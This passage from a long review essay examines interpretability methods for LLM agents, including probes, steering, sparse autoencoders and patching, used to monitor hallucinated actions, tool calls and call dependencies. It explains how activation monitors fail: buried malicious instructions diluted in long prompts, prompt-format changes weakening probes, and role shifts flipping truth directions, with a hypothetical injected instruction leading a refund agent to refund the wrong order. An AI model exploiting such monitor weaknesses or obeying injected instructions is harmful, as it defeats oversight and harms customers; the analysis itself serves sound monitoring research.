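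The later divergence doesn't matter for explaining the first action. At that step, the two prompts are the same except for one missing entry, which is very close to what patching requires. With a success rate of 38%, a researcher has to discard most attempts, but 300 episodes should still yield dozens of usable pairs. Deleting an entry shifts every token after it, so swapping in a dummy entry of the same length would be cleaner. The prompt also contains a summary of the page, so the model may sometimes name the deleted element after seeing it there, and the study would count that as a hallucination even though the element exists. The 38% may also be unusual cases in which the model was already close to making something up. Patching within a step is still possible, but it is laborious, and the result would cover only failures that a deletion can induce.

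### What the early warning shows

The probes did much better than the component tests. The researchers trained linear probes at each of the three positions in all 28 layers, using 1,433 actions for training, 282 for development and 356 for testing. They split the data by episode, so no test action came from a training episode. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written any tokens, the layer 18 probe reached an AUC of 0.80. The probes at the two later positions did even better.

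Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model commits itself before it starts to write, and that this violates the assumption of temporal locality. They add that context from earlier steps may have influenced the commitment.

The prompt and the weights determine the distribution over everything the model might write, so they also fix the probability that it will hallucinate. Some advance signal should therefore exist in any model. The probe shows that a linear classifier can read much of this signal from one vector, which is useful for monitoring. But a high risk of hallucinating is not the same as a commitment to do so. The probe may be detecting a risky situation, such as a page without a search box combined with a task that seems to call for one.

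The second half doesn't follow. The end of the prompt belongs to the same call as the hallucinated action, so the signal comes earlier in the text but within the same step of the run. Nothing here shows that the failure began in a previous call. Past steps could matter simply because the history lines include verdicts, and an agent that has just failed on a page is probably still on that page and likely to fail again. To check this, one could read the probe only at first steps, where there is no history, or remove the history and see whether the score changes.

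A similar worry applies to the later positions. At the start of the selector, the signal is already strong at the first layer, which can do little complex computation. By that position, the model has written its thought and the type of action. If typing goes wrong more often than clicking, a probe could do well just by detecting which of the two the model chose. A classifier given only the action type would be a simple baseline.

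### Steering works, up to a point

To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, the researchers steered the model by using the probe's weights to push its activations towards the valid side. For the best results at each position, the table gives the share of hallucinated actions that became valid and the share of valid actions that became hallucinated.

| Where they steered | Layer | Strength α | Fixed | Broken |
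|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector | 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector value | 18 | 20 | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Start of the selector, new list format | 17 | 40 | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The 85% fixed by steering far exceeds the 8.9% fixed by the component interventions, and it shows that the direction affects what the model does. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the component interventions took place at the start of the selector value, where steering fixes 46.3%. Part of the gap therefore comes from the position of the intervention. Steering strength also matters, since at α = 80, steering at the start of the selector broke 96.9% of the valid actions and fixed none of the hallucinated ones.

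Steering at the end of the prompt fixes fewer than half of the cases, which is also some evidence against the claim about early commitment. If the decision were essentially complete by then, one might expect steering there to work well. This isn't decisive, since the effect of steering at one position can fade while the model writes its thought. But the result is consistent with a mistake that is already likely at the end of the prompt and becomes settled during writing.

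The last row of the table gives the results after the researchers presented the same kind of action list as numbered text instead of JSON, a structured data format, and asked the model to answer in the new style. This change shouldn't matter, but the probe became much less accurate, and the same steering vector now fixed 58.1%. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the direction is entangled with the format and doesn't represent hallucination alone.

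The samples are small. Every fix rate reported for the original format matches a whole number of cases out of 41, which would make the headline result 35 out of 41. The figures for the new format fit 18 out of 31. A rough 95% interval for the loss runs from 7 to 48 percentage points, so there is probably a loss, but its size is very uncertain. The fix rate in the new format was still rising with α, from 19.4% to 41.9% to 58.1%, so a larger α might have recovered some of the loss. A direction that fixes more than half of the cases in an unfamiliar format has captured something beyond the format. However, someone who edits the prompt template of a deployed agent may weaken its monitor without changing the model.

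### The sparse autoencoder

Aghzal and colleagues also applied an existing SAE for the same model, with 131,072 features, 64 of which are active at each token. They ranked the features by how differently they fired in hallucinated and valid cases, then looked at which words the top ten promote. Most of the words were unrelated to the behaviour. They attribute this to the SAE's training on ordinary text, which contains little about acting in an environment.

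That explanation is plausible but untested, and separating it from the alternatives would take a second SAE trained on agents' runs. One alternative is the choice of layer. The study used layer 27 because patching showed the largest recovery there, but one would expect that from the last layer of any network. The best probe and steering results came from layers 17 and 18, where an SAE would have had a better chance of finding something like "plans to use a search box".

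### Would more careful use be enough?

Aghzal and colleagues argue that better experimental design won't be enough to extend existing tools to agents. They agree that the tools give partial insights, citing their own probe and patching results, but say these insights fall short of an explanation someone can act on. When many components jointly cause a behavior, testing them one by one quickly becomes intractable, and counterfactual methods can fail as the number of variables grows. They call these fundamental challenges that current causal methods can't yet handle.

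This answer understates the reply, at least for single decisions. Several of the study's negative results have specific, fixable causes: the layer of the SAE, the position of the component interventions, and the use of a single corrupted copy. Other work has built the pairs that this study lacked. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) pairs prompts that lead a model to call a tool with prompts that lead it to answer in text. It swaps the outputs of single components between the paired prompts and finds attention heads whose replacement substantially shifts the model towards a call. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) reports that a model's attention to each tool's description can be used to read and steer which tool it selects, although in real failures the model usually attends most to the correct tool but picks another.

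Both concern one decision in one call, with a small set of options. Controlled prompts seem to make the difference. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), a few attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct account for most of the effect when the model selects which rule to apply in a logic exercise. That model is about the same size as the web agent's, so size alone doesn't explain why one computation looks concentrated and the other spread out.

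Careful use of these methods therefore looks promising for explaining why the model chose this action given this prompt. It helps much less with failures that build up over many steps. The position paper's pessimism is easier to share there, although its experiments covered only one small model and one type of error. Its appendix extends the argument to robots, coding agents and tool-calling agents by citing other people's studies of how those fail. The paper acknowledges that its test was narrow and states a belief that the challenges would hold elsewhere. That may well be right, but nobody can score competing explanations of multi-step failures until there is a benchmark with known causes, which the paper also calls for.

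### The claim about agentic systems in general

Zhu and colleagues go further in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describing a fundamental mismatch between current interpretability techniques and the ways agentic systems fail. By agentic systems, they mainly mean systems of several cooperating agents. They grant that the techniques work on individual components, often without much modification, but see problems in combining the results.

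They give three reasons. First, explanations of different components come in different units, so it is hard to compare an attention map with a log of tool calls. Second, errors carry over from one step to later ones. A misreading at step t may narrow the reasoning at t+2, affect the choice of tool at t+4 and cause a failure only at t+7. Third, a production system handles many requests at once, which makes it hard to tell which explanation belongs to which failure.

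Their most specific argument concerns SHAP, a popular method for dividing credit for a result among its contributors. It uses the Shapley value from game theory. If v(S) is the system's score when only the parts in the set S are working, and N is the set of all n parts, the credit for part i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

which averages how much part i adds over every order in which one could switch the parts on. Zhu and colleagues object that an agent's perception, planning, reasoning and tool use depend on one another, so most subsets either make no sense or fail trivially. SHAP then can't assign credit in a meaningful way.

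If a system has four indispensable parts, it scores 1 with all four switched on and 0 otherwise, so only the last part switched on adds anything. Each part comes last in a quarter of the possible orders and gets a credit of 1/4. These credits fairly describe how much the system needs each part, but they are useless for finding the cause of a particular failure. This problem comes from treating whole modules as the contributors. The same formula can divide credit among the messages in an agent's prompt, and a researcher can remove most of those one at a time and still have a working agent, so the example shows a poor choice of parts more than a limit of single-pass methods.

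The paper reports no experiments. It supports its claims with surveys, hypothetical failures and the SHAP example, but it only asserts its strongest claim, that failures of the whole system can't be reduced to explanations of its components. Labelling logs properly would largely solve the problem of many simultaneous requests. The most substantial point is that errors can surface several steps later, but neither this paper nor the web-agent study measured how often this happens.

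## Can probes, learned features and steering be used at every step?

The simplest way to extend a single-pass method to a run is to apply it unchanged just before each action. Before the refund agent's second call, a probe computes a score from the activations at the end of the prompt, and it does the same with the new activations before the third call. The developer gets one score per step while the agent is still running, but each score describes one decision and doesn't connect it to earlier ones.

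This takes little computation, because the network produces the activations anyway. Collecting them can be harder. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of tool-calling errors in 18 models, used a fast serving program that returned activations only for the last layer, so the study ran the finished text through a slower program to collect those from the other layers. That works for a study, but a live monitor needs the activations before the tool runs.

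### Is a tool needed, and how risky is it?

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, designed a monitor of this kind at the bank Barclays. They took multi-step runs from an Nvidia dataset of tool use and split them into single decisions, each with only the context up to that point. They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on these contexts and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers. They used existing SAEs to turn the averages into features, which they fed to linear probes. One probe predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk.

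The risk labels come from keywords. Lookups count as low risk, creating a file as medium, and changing a password, sending an email or running shell commands as high. The scheme labels 920 of its 968 tools low risk.

On held-out steps, about half of which need a tool, the tool-need probe is right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The risk probe is right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time, but always predicting "low" would be almost as accurate, because 89% and 87% of those steps are low-risk. The number of high-risk actions the probe identifies is more informative, at 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

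In an appendix, Tatsat and Shater train the same probes on the raw activations, without an SAE. Accuracy on tool need rises to 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma, and the risk probes improve too. They keep the SAE because a person can inspect the features behind a warning, which matters in a bank that has to justify its decisions.

The features vary in how informative they are. The top GPT-OSS features for tool need have labels such as numerical data, coordinates, and legal and formal language. An auditor would learn from them that the prompt contains many numbers, which explains little. The risk features are more convincing because all five listed for Gemma concern passwords, logins or accounts.

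To test whether the features matter, Tatsat and Shater set the top ones to zero and reran the tool-need probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed 4 of the probe's 10 predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater never ran the agent with the features removed, so they didn't measure any effect on its actions, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what causes a tool call.

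The monitor seems most useful for catching missed tool calls. In a replay of 760 held-out episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. In the held-out test, it flagged about the same share of all steps that needed a tool, so the signal seems no weaker when the agent fails to call one. The probe also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

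Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without retraining, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark of tool use. The tool-need probe agreed with the correct answer 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. They present this as useful transfer, but their reported error rates for the two agents imply that about 88% of these steps need a tool. Always answering "needed" would therefore be about as accurate as the GPT-OSS probe and more accurate than the Gemma probe. The risk probe transferred worse. In a trading episode that the paper prints step by step, it rates all five actions as high-risk, including two lookups.

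### What the labels mean

A tool can be "needed" in more than one sense, and the labels determine which one a probe learns. Tatsat and Shater use the next action in the recorded run as the label, so their probe predicts which action would come next in a good run from that dataset. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead has each model answer without tools and labels a tool necessary if the model fails. A probe at the last prompt token predicts this label with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, and it still works where the model doesn't act on the information.

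*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains a separate probe to predict whether the model will call a tool. A monitor could use both probes. If the first indicates that the model needs a tool and the second that it won't call one, the scaffold can step in before the model makes up an answer.

Probes can also learn to detect something in the prompt that gives the label away. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines monitors for agents that secretly work together. A probe trained on agents instructed to collude mostly detected the instruction. The paper's alternative is to give every agent the same prompt and compare those that colluded with those that refused.

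A developer could do the same with the refund agent by running it many times on one message and training a probe to predict whether it pays the refund. The activations at the end of the first prompt would be the same in every run, so the probe would have to use activations from later positions, after the model has started writing.

### Checking a call before it runs

A monitor can also check a tool call after the model writes it and before the scaffold executes it. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network to do this using final-layer activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. They collected 2,411 calls per model from agents with calculators for finance, health and similar topics. They counted a call as hallucinated if its function name or arguments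 didn't match a reference call, a broader definition than the web-agent study used.

The classifier's best accuracy is 86%, for GPT-OSS 20B, but it catches only 53% of that model's hallucinated calls. The recall of 0.86 in the paper's comparison with other methods is an average over correct and hallucinated calls. For Qwen-7B, the classifier's accuracy is 74%, lower than the 83% it would get by approving every call. Healy and colleagues set aside only a fifth of the data for testing, but for two of the three models, the counts in the results add up to all 2,411 calls. The figures may therefore include calls the classifier was trained on.

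They also asked the agent the same question three times and measured how well its calls agreed. This caught 79% of GPT-OSS's hallucinated calls with essentially no false alarms, and it needs no access to activations. The classifier's advantage is that it adds almost no delay, which may be decisive for frequent, low-stakes actions. But a shop can probably wait for two more answers before refunding several hundred dollars.

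### The tool-call vector

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, the study of paired prompts from the previous section, goes beyond probing by changing the model's decision. It works mainly with Qwen3-8B, which starts every tool call with a special marker. The model calls a tool if this marker is the most likely first token of its response, so a single forward pass determines the decision.

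The two prompts in each pair differ by one verb. When asked to "write" a function, the model calls a file-writing tool, and when asked to "discuss" it, the model replies in text. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb flips the decision. They then copied the residual stream from the "write" version into the "discuss" version, one layer and position at a time. This patching has an effect at the verb in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, patching the last position restores the tool call in every held-out pair.

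The tool-call vector is the average difference at that layer and position over the 300 training pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σ_i [h(write_i) − h(discuss_i)]

Here h is the residual-stream vector, and "write" and "discuss" each stand for a group of five verbs. Adding μ to the held-out "discuss" prompts raises the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowers the rate from 100% to 0%.

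The evidence suggests that "discuss" suppresses a tool call the model would otherwise make, not that "write" triggers one. The average probability of a call is 0.85 with a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". The model's tendency to call the tool comes mainly from the part of the system prompt that explains how to format a call. Without that part the probability is close to zero, and with only that part it is close to one for both kinds of request.

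Verbs like "discuss" activate features in layers 21 to 23 that push against the direction of μ, while verbs like "write" mostly don't affect the tendency to call the tool. When the researchers removed the effect of five of these features, out of 655,360, the model called the tool on 25.5% of the prompts that had previously produced only text. An agent may therefore make an unwanted call because nothing in the prompt suppressed it. A developer who looks only for what triggered the refund could miss this.

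Whether a verb leads the model to call a tool depends on which tools are available. "Review" leads to a call 4% of the time when the only tool writes files, and 100% of the time when the only tool submits reviews. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that deleting the tool a request needs shifts the activations at the last prompt token towards the tool the model will use instead.

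The researchers also applied the vector, unchanged, in the middle of conversations from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. These prompts have 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting μ suppressed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length suppressed 1.5% of calls and produced none. The direction still affects the decision in a long run but no longer controls it completely. Results for the seven models tested range from 36.7% to 97.0% for subtracting and from 7.5% to 92.0% for adding.

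The experiments on Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off, so the model didn't write out its reasoning before answering. Many current agents reason first, and by the time such an agent reaches the marker, its own text may have already determined whether it calls a tool. The study also changed only one decision at a time and didn't measure whether adding or suppressing calls helped with the task.

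### Does a direction keep its meaning?

Using one probe throughout a run assumes that its direction means the same thing at step 50 as at step 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B. They paired yes/no questions with each possible answer and trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using the activations at the answer. They then put the same kinds of questions at different points in a conversation and computed

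margin = Σ_q [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the classifier's score. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the direction has flipped.

In one conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stays roughly the same throughout for basic science questions, but becomes negative for questions about chakras. It also becomes negative for questions about the model's consciousness during a conversation on that subject.

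The direction may have flipped because it never represented truth, only the answer the model is supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule this out by including training prompts that announce an "opposite day", on which the model should give false answers. The resulting direction no longer depended on whether the model was answering truthfully, but it still flipped in both conversations.

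They suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin swings back and forth as the speaker changes. Science-fiction stories have a much weaker effect. The model's answers change too, and its accuracy on the chakra questions falls from 77.8% to zero. The probe may still be detecting what counts as true within the role. Either way, a lie detector built on it would be wrong, and a routine check with science questions would not reveal the problem.

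Lampinen and colleagues put their questions at the end of the conversation each time, so the flips affect only newly computed vectors. They can therefore affect a monitor that reads the newest tokens, but not one that reads only the customer's original message.

The study covers only a few conversations, and none of them involve tools. An agent looking up orders may be much less prone to this than a chatbot persuaded that it is a god. A hidden instruction that gives the agent a new role seems the most likely trigger, though nobody in these studies tried it. Tests on small agents may also make probes look more stable than they are, since the 4B version of Gemma showed little change while the 12B and 27B versions both flipped.

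The same question applies to SAEs, because people usually give a feature one name and expect that name to apply throughout the text. Lampinen and colleagues raised this concern but didn't test any SAEs.

They did test steering, using a separate direction taken just before the model answers. Adding this direction pushes the model towards "yes" in an empty context and in the consciousness conversation, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. A steering vector that works in one long context may therefore do the opposite in another.

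Steering at every step also affects later steps, because whatever the model writes under steering becomes part of its later prompts. The changed activations may also stay in the server's cache, where later calls can attend to them, unless the server recomputes the prompt from the text. Small error rates also add up. The best steering result in the web-agent study broke 7% of valid actions. If those errors were independent, an agent that would otherwise have made ten valid choices would have about an even chance of still making all ten. Even an accurate detector can do harm when it is used to trigger interventions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic with an AUC of 0.94 that could lower agents' success.

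### From token scores to one score

A probe can score every token in a prompt, but the monitor has to combine these scores into one. If s_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens, the usual choices are:

- the mean, (1/n) Σ_j s_j
- the maximum, max_j s_j
- attention pooling, Σ_j a_j s_j, where the weights a_j add up to 1 and the probe computes them from the activations, so that it can learn which tokens deserve more weight

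Suppose that the 20 tokens of an instruction buried in the customer's message score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score is above zero. The mean over the 200-token message is 0.1, so the monitor raises an alarm. The mean over the 1,900-token transcript after the second call is −0.88, so the monitor misses the instruction. Taking the maximum instead gives 10 both times, but each additional harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. Attention pooling can give the relevant tokens more weight, but thousands of irrelevant tokens with small weights may still outweigh them.

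Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured these effects at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with code, often to nearly a million tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
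|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention within a sliding window, then maximum | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The sliding-window probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. It performs nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Pooling matters much less for short texts. Healy and colleagues compared ten methods on tool calls, and their accuracies ranged only from 73.9% to 74.6%.

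The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but it covers inputs to a chatbot rather than agents' runs. The closest test to a run uses conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The sliding-window probe missed 26% of attacks in this test. Activations inside a ten-token window can carry information from earlier turns, but the probe can use that information only if it has learned to recognize it.

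### False alarms over a run

A monitor that checks every step and stops the agent at the first alarm is taking a maximum over steps. If the chance of a false alarm at each harmless step is p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a harmless 200-step run would have a 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, chance of at least one false alarm. The average run would have two. The probe would need a false-alarm rate of about one step in 20,000 to interrupt only one such run in a hundred. At the 23% rate of Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe, even a ten-step run would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

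The steps of a real run are not independent, because consecutive prompts share most of their text. If a probe takes the maximum score over the whole prompt, a harmless phrase in the customer's message that triggers it once will trigger it again at every step until the scaffold removes the phrase. The agent's task, tools and writing style also tend to stay the same throughout a run.

Dependence between steps changes where false alarms occur but not their average number, which is still two per run. Suppose that 5% of runs contain something that falsely sets off the probe at a fifth of their steps, and the other runs have no false alarms. The rate is still 1% per step, but only 5% of runs are affected, with about 40 false alarms each. The 87% figure is therefore probably too high for most agents, though in principle it could be too low if the alarms were spread more evenly than chance would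 spread them.

A second or third alarm in the same run may add little evidence, since it can have the same harmless cause as the first. Missed detections can also share a cause. If its misses were independent, a probe that catches 53% of bad calls would catch at least one out of five 98% of the time. But if it can't detect one type of bad call and the agent keeps making that type, the probe may miss all five.

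A developer can avoid assuming that steps are independent by setting the threshold on whole runs. For example, with 300 recorded harmless runs, the developer would take the highest score from each run and choose a threshold that only three of those scores exceed. About 1% of similar runs should then trigger a false alarm, regardless of how the steps depend on one another. This estimate is rough because it rests on three runs, and it applies only to runs of about the same length.

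False alarms also matter less if they lead to a second check instead of stopping the agent. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, though the error bars were wide, and cost about a fiftieth as much as checking everything with the language model. For an agent with two false alarms in 200 steps, the two extra checks would add little cost. The developer would still have to set the thresholds again after any change to the model or, as the web-agent probe's results showed, to the prompt format.

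## Can activations link one call to a later one?

Step-by-step probe scores don't show that the refund agent's third call depends on the order record from the first. Such links are often visible in the transcript. For example, the lookup returns an order number, and the refund command contains the same number. If the network also represents these links in its activations, a researcher could in principle use the activations to read the structure of a run as well as the state of each step.

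### Reading the links between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a probe on activations to link one tool call to a later one. They ran Qwen3-32B as the agent in the retail part of τ-bench, where simulated customers make requests and the agent works on a simulated shop database. Of the 120 runs, 105 contained at least two tool calls. Pairing every call i with every later call j in the same run gives 1,129 pairs.

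They then built the graph that the probe has to recover. Each tool call is a node, and an arrow runs from call i to call j if i's output supplied an argument of j. They assigned arrows automatically by looking for a string of at least four characters that appears in both i's output and j's arguments. For example, if a user lookup returns the user ID 123 in a labelled field and the arguments of a later order lookup contain the same field, an arrow connects the two calls. They counted 286 connected pairs.

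This rule finds a link only when the agent copies a value. It misses the link when the agent counts the items in an order and passes on the count, or cancels an order because a check came back negative.

The probe is a logistic regression. For each pair, it takes the residual stream just after call i and just after call j, averages each over seven layers, and joins the results into a list of 10,240 numbers. Sun and Kazakov tested it on each run after training it on all the others. The AUC is 0.869, with a 95% interval from 0.801 to 0.930. A probe on any single layer from layer 14 of 64 onwards does about as well.

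It matters where the probe reads. The vector just after call i can't contain that call's result, because causal masking blocks information from later tokens. By the vector just after call j, the model has already written j's arguments, so the link is in the text and a string search would find it. The probe therefore doesn't help a developer who only wants a list of links, but it can show whether the network represents the links internally.

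### What the probe might be reading instead

Retail calls follow a routine in which the agent finds the user, fetches the order and then changes or cancels it. A classifier could guess many of the links from this routine alone, so Sun and Kazakov compared the probe with several simpler classifiers.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Activations, with the labels shuffled (best of 500 attempts) | 0.565 |
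| Positions of the two calls and length of the run | 0.792 |
| The same positions, plus activations from an untrained network | 0.738 |
| Tool names and positions | 0.823 |
| Text overlap, tool names and positions | 0.830 |

Shuffling the labels shows that the probe didn't just memorise its training data. Call position is a much tougher comparison: a baseline using five numbers about the order of the calls scores 0.792, so the activations add only about 0.08 (interval 0.03 to 0.13). They add about 0.04 over the last two baselines.

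A string search produced the labels, so running the same search on the text would score 1 by construction. Sun and Kazakov treat the text-overlap classifier as a ceiling for what the surface of the text can reveal, but it is only a weak text-based classifier. Beating it doesn't show that the activations contain anything the text doesn't.

A stricter set of labels gives better evidence. A pair gets an arrow only if a complete ID from i's output reappears as an ID argument of j, which removes accidental overlaps of a few characters. With these labels, the probe's AUC rises to 0.947, while the AUC from positions alone falls to 0.658. The arrow counts reported for the original rule are inconsistent, with 414 in the appendix and 286 in the main text. Still, the probe's gain of nearly 0.3 over positions alone is hard to attribute to the routine.

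The probe also detects indirect links, where i feeds a call that feeds j. It reaches 0.986 on these, compared with 0.823 for positions. The average gain over three repetitions of the whole experiment is 0.155, and on Llama-3.3-70B it is 0.134. Sun and Kazakov warn that detecting indirect links may be an easier task, because the unlinked pairs may be easier to tell apart from the linked ones.

### Changed values and changed structure

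Sun and Kazakov tested whether the probe responds to the pattern of links or to the particular IDs in them. They altered one tool result about halfway through each run and let the agent continue. In one version they changed an ID. In the other they replaced the whole result with an empty one, which forces the agent to adapt its plan. They report effect sizes (the average change divided by its spread) of 0.06 for the changed ID and 0.87 for the empty result, and conclude that the probe tracks structure.

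However, the two figures measure different things. The 0.06 is the change in the decoded graph's distance from the correct one, while the 0.87 is the distance between the graphs decoded from the altered and unaltered runs. On the measure used for the changed IDs, the empty result has an effect of 0.00, so the retail experiment shows no contrast when both effects are measured the same way. Also, a later call would have used only 32 of the 120 changed IDs.

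A second experiment, on the ComplexFuncBench benchmark, is more convincing. Sun and Kazakov replayed 185 recorded runs with all the later calls held fixed, so the agent couldn't change its plan. The effect was 0.02 when they swapped a value and 0.70 when they emptied the result.

This supports their conclusion, but it also suggests a weakness. If a later call used the value that was replaced, that call no longer matches the result, so the link is gone by the original definition, yet the probe's reading stays the same. The probe may be detecting that an order number came back and that a tool which takes order numbers ran afterwards. Suppose an injected instruction gets the refund agent to refund a different order from the one it looked up. A developer would badly want to know that the link is broken, but a probe like this one might well show it as intact.

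### Where the order of calls is enough

If the probe uses information beyond the order of calls, its advantage over a position-only baseline should be smaller on benchmarks where order nearly determines the links. Sun and Kazakov tested this with indirect links.

| Benchmark | AUC from positions | Added by activations |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHop | 0.805 | +0.161 |
| τ-bench retail (average of three repetitions) | 0.82 | +0.155 |
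| ComplexFuncBench | 0.872 | +0.060 |
| TaskBench | 0.891 | −0.02 |

On TaskBench, where the model writes a complete plan in one go and receives no results along the way, the added signal disappears (interval −0.047 to 0.007). The probe still scores 0.888, so the result would have looked strong without the position baseline. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark from the previous section, only one of 4,525 pairs has an indirect link, so the effect can't be tested. The trend in the table fits the prediction, but it rests on only four benchmarks.

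Knowing the links didn't help predict how a run would end. After two calls, a classifier based on the link probe predicted failure with an AUC of 0.616, compared with 0.653 for one based on positions. The agent failed 92 of the 105 runs, so the test included few successes.

### Does the agent use the link?

The evidence so far is correlational. To test for causation, Sun and Kazakov found 80 pairs of runs that begin with the same sequence of tools and whose graphs differ by one link. They took the vector at the source call in one run, the donor, and patched it into the other.

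The probe's reading moved towards the donor's graph by up to 0.016. Some of this shift is automatic, because the patched vector is one of the probe's own inputs. In a better version of the test, the change spread through the network and the probe was read only at the later call, which was not patched. Patching layer 57 moved that reading 0.008 towards the donor's graph (interval 0.006 to 0.011), with a shift in that direction in 87.5% of the pairs. Patching layer 41 moved it 0.011 away from the donor's graph, and patching layer 14 had no clear effect.

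Llama-3.3-70B showed larger shifts, of 0.084 and 0.069, at two late layers. I would not rely on this result, because patching the embedding layer, the negative control, produced a shift of 0.080, with an interval wide enough to include zero.

The agent's next tool call did not change in a single pair, on either model.

The patch on Qwen shows that a vector at one call causally affects activations at a later call. But many kinds of information spread through a transcript without affecting what the agent does. The patch didn't change the tool call, so it doesn't show that the model uses this link.

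Sun and Kazakov's results also don't show that the model doesn't use the link. They report the agent's behaviour only for patches at the embedding layer and at very late layers (57 of 64 in Qwen and 78 of 80 in Llama). A patch at layer 57 leaves only seven layers to change a decision that may already be nearly settled. The patch also replaces the vector at only one position, so attention heads can still copy the order number from the tool result, which stays in the context. A fairer test would patch the order number itself in the early layers and check whether the number in the later command changes. It probably would, since that is close to editing the text, so the test would be useful mainly for finding which positions and layers are enough.

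### How far patching and attribution graphs reach

Patching can link one call to a later one. When an agent only appends to its transcript, one forward pass covers all the calls in it, so a researcher can patch the activations at the order record from the first call and measure the effect on the refund command in the third. An attribution graph can also trace the order number in the command back to the record. Because the graph method freezes attention patterns, the graph wouldn't show why the model picked this order rather than another in the context.

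There is a more basic limit. A pass over a recorded transcript holds fixed everything the agent wrote along the way. Let x be the customer's message, z the text of the second call and y the refund command. Leaving the order record aside, the probability of the refund is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The message can affect the refund indirectly, by changing what the model writes in the second call (the first factor), and directly, through the third call's attention to the message (the second factor). Patching the message in the recorded transcript tests only the second factor, and only for the z in that transcript.

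Suppose the agent decides on a refund 90% of the time with the buried instruction and 5% of the time without it, and carries out 99% of those decisions. The instruction raises the chance of a refund by about 84 percentage points. But if the researcher patches out the instruction while the words "refund the full amount" remain in the transcript, the refund command stays about as likely as before, so the instruction would look harmless.

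Attribution graphs have the same limit. Their paths end at input tokens, and the words the model wrote in the second call are input tokens in the third, so a graph of the third call stops before the computation that produced them. A researcher can draw another graph for the point where the model wrote "refund" in the second call and join the two by hand. But the researcher has to choose which word to continue from, and the join is not a derivative, because the software sampled that word at random. Researchers can still estimate how an internal change would alter the average outcome, but only by sampling many continuations.

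A tool call takes the path outside the network, so no gradient runs from the order record back to the lookup command. This matters little for a simple lookup, because it is clear which command produced which result. But finding out what a different command would have returned requires running the tool. Compacting the context between the second and third calls would also remove the direct path through attention.

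### Tracing a decision back through the agent's own text

If the agent's own words hide earlier influences on an output, an obvious next step is to explain those words too. Several recent methods do this for attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the tokens before it.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, describe two problems with the older methods. The methods explain one output token at a time, which becomes very slow for a long response, and they give most of the credit to the model's reasoning. In a pilot test, reasoning tokens received between 80% and over 90% of the credit, and the share of the relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. The pilot used a single example, but one would expect the same elsewhere, since a model that has just worked out an answer only has to copy it.

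Their method, FlashTrace, scores how much an earlier token's contribution z adds to a vector y inside the network:

score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

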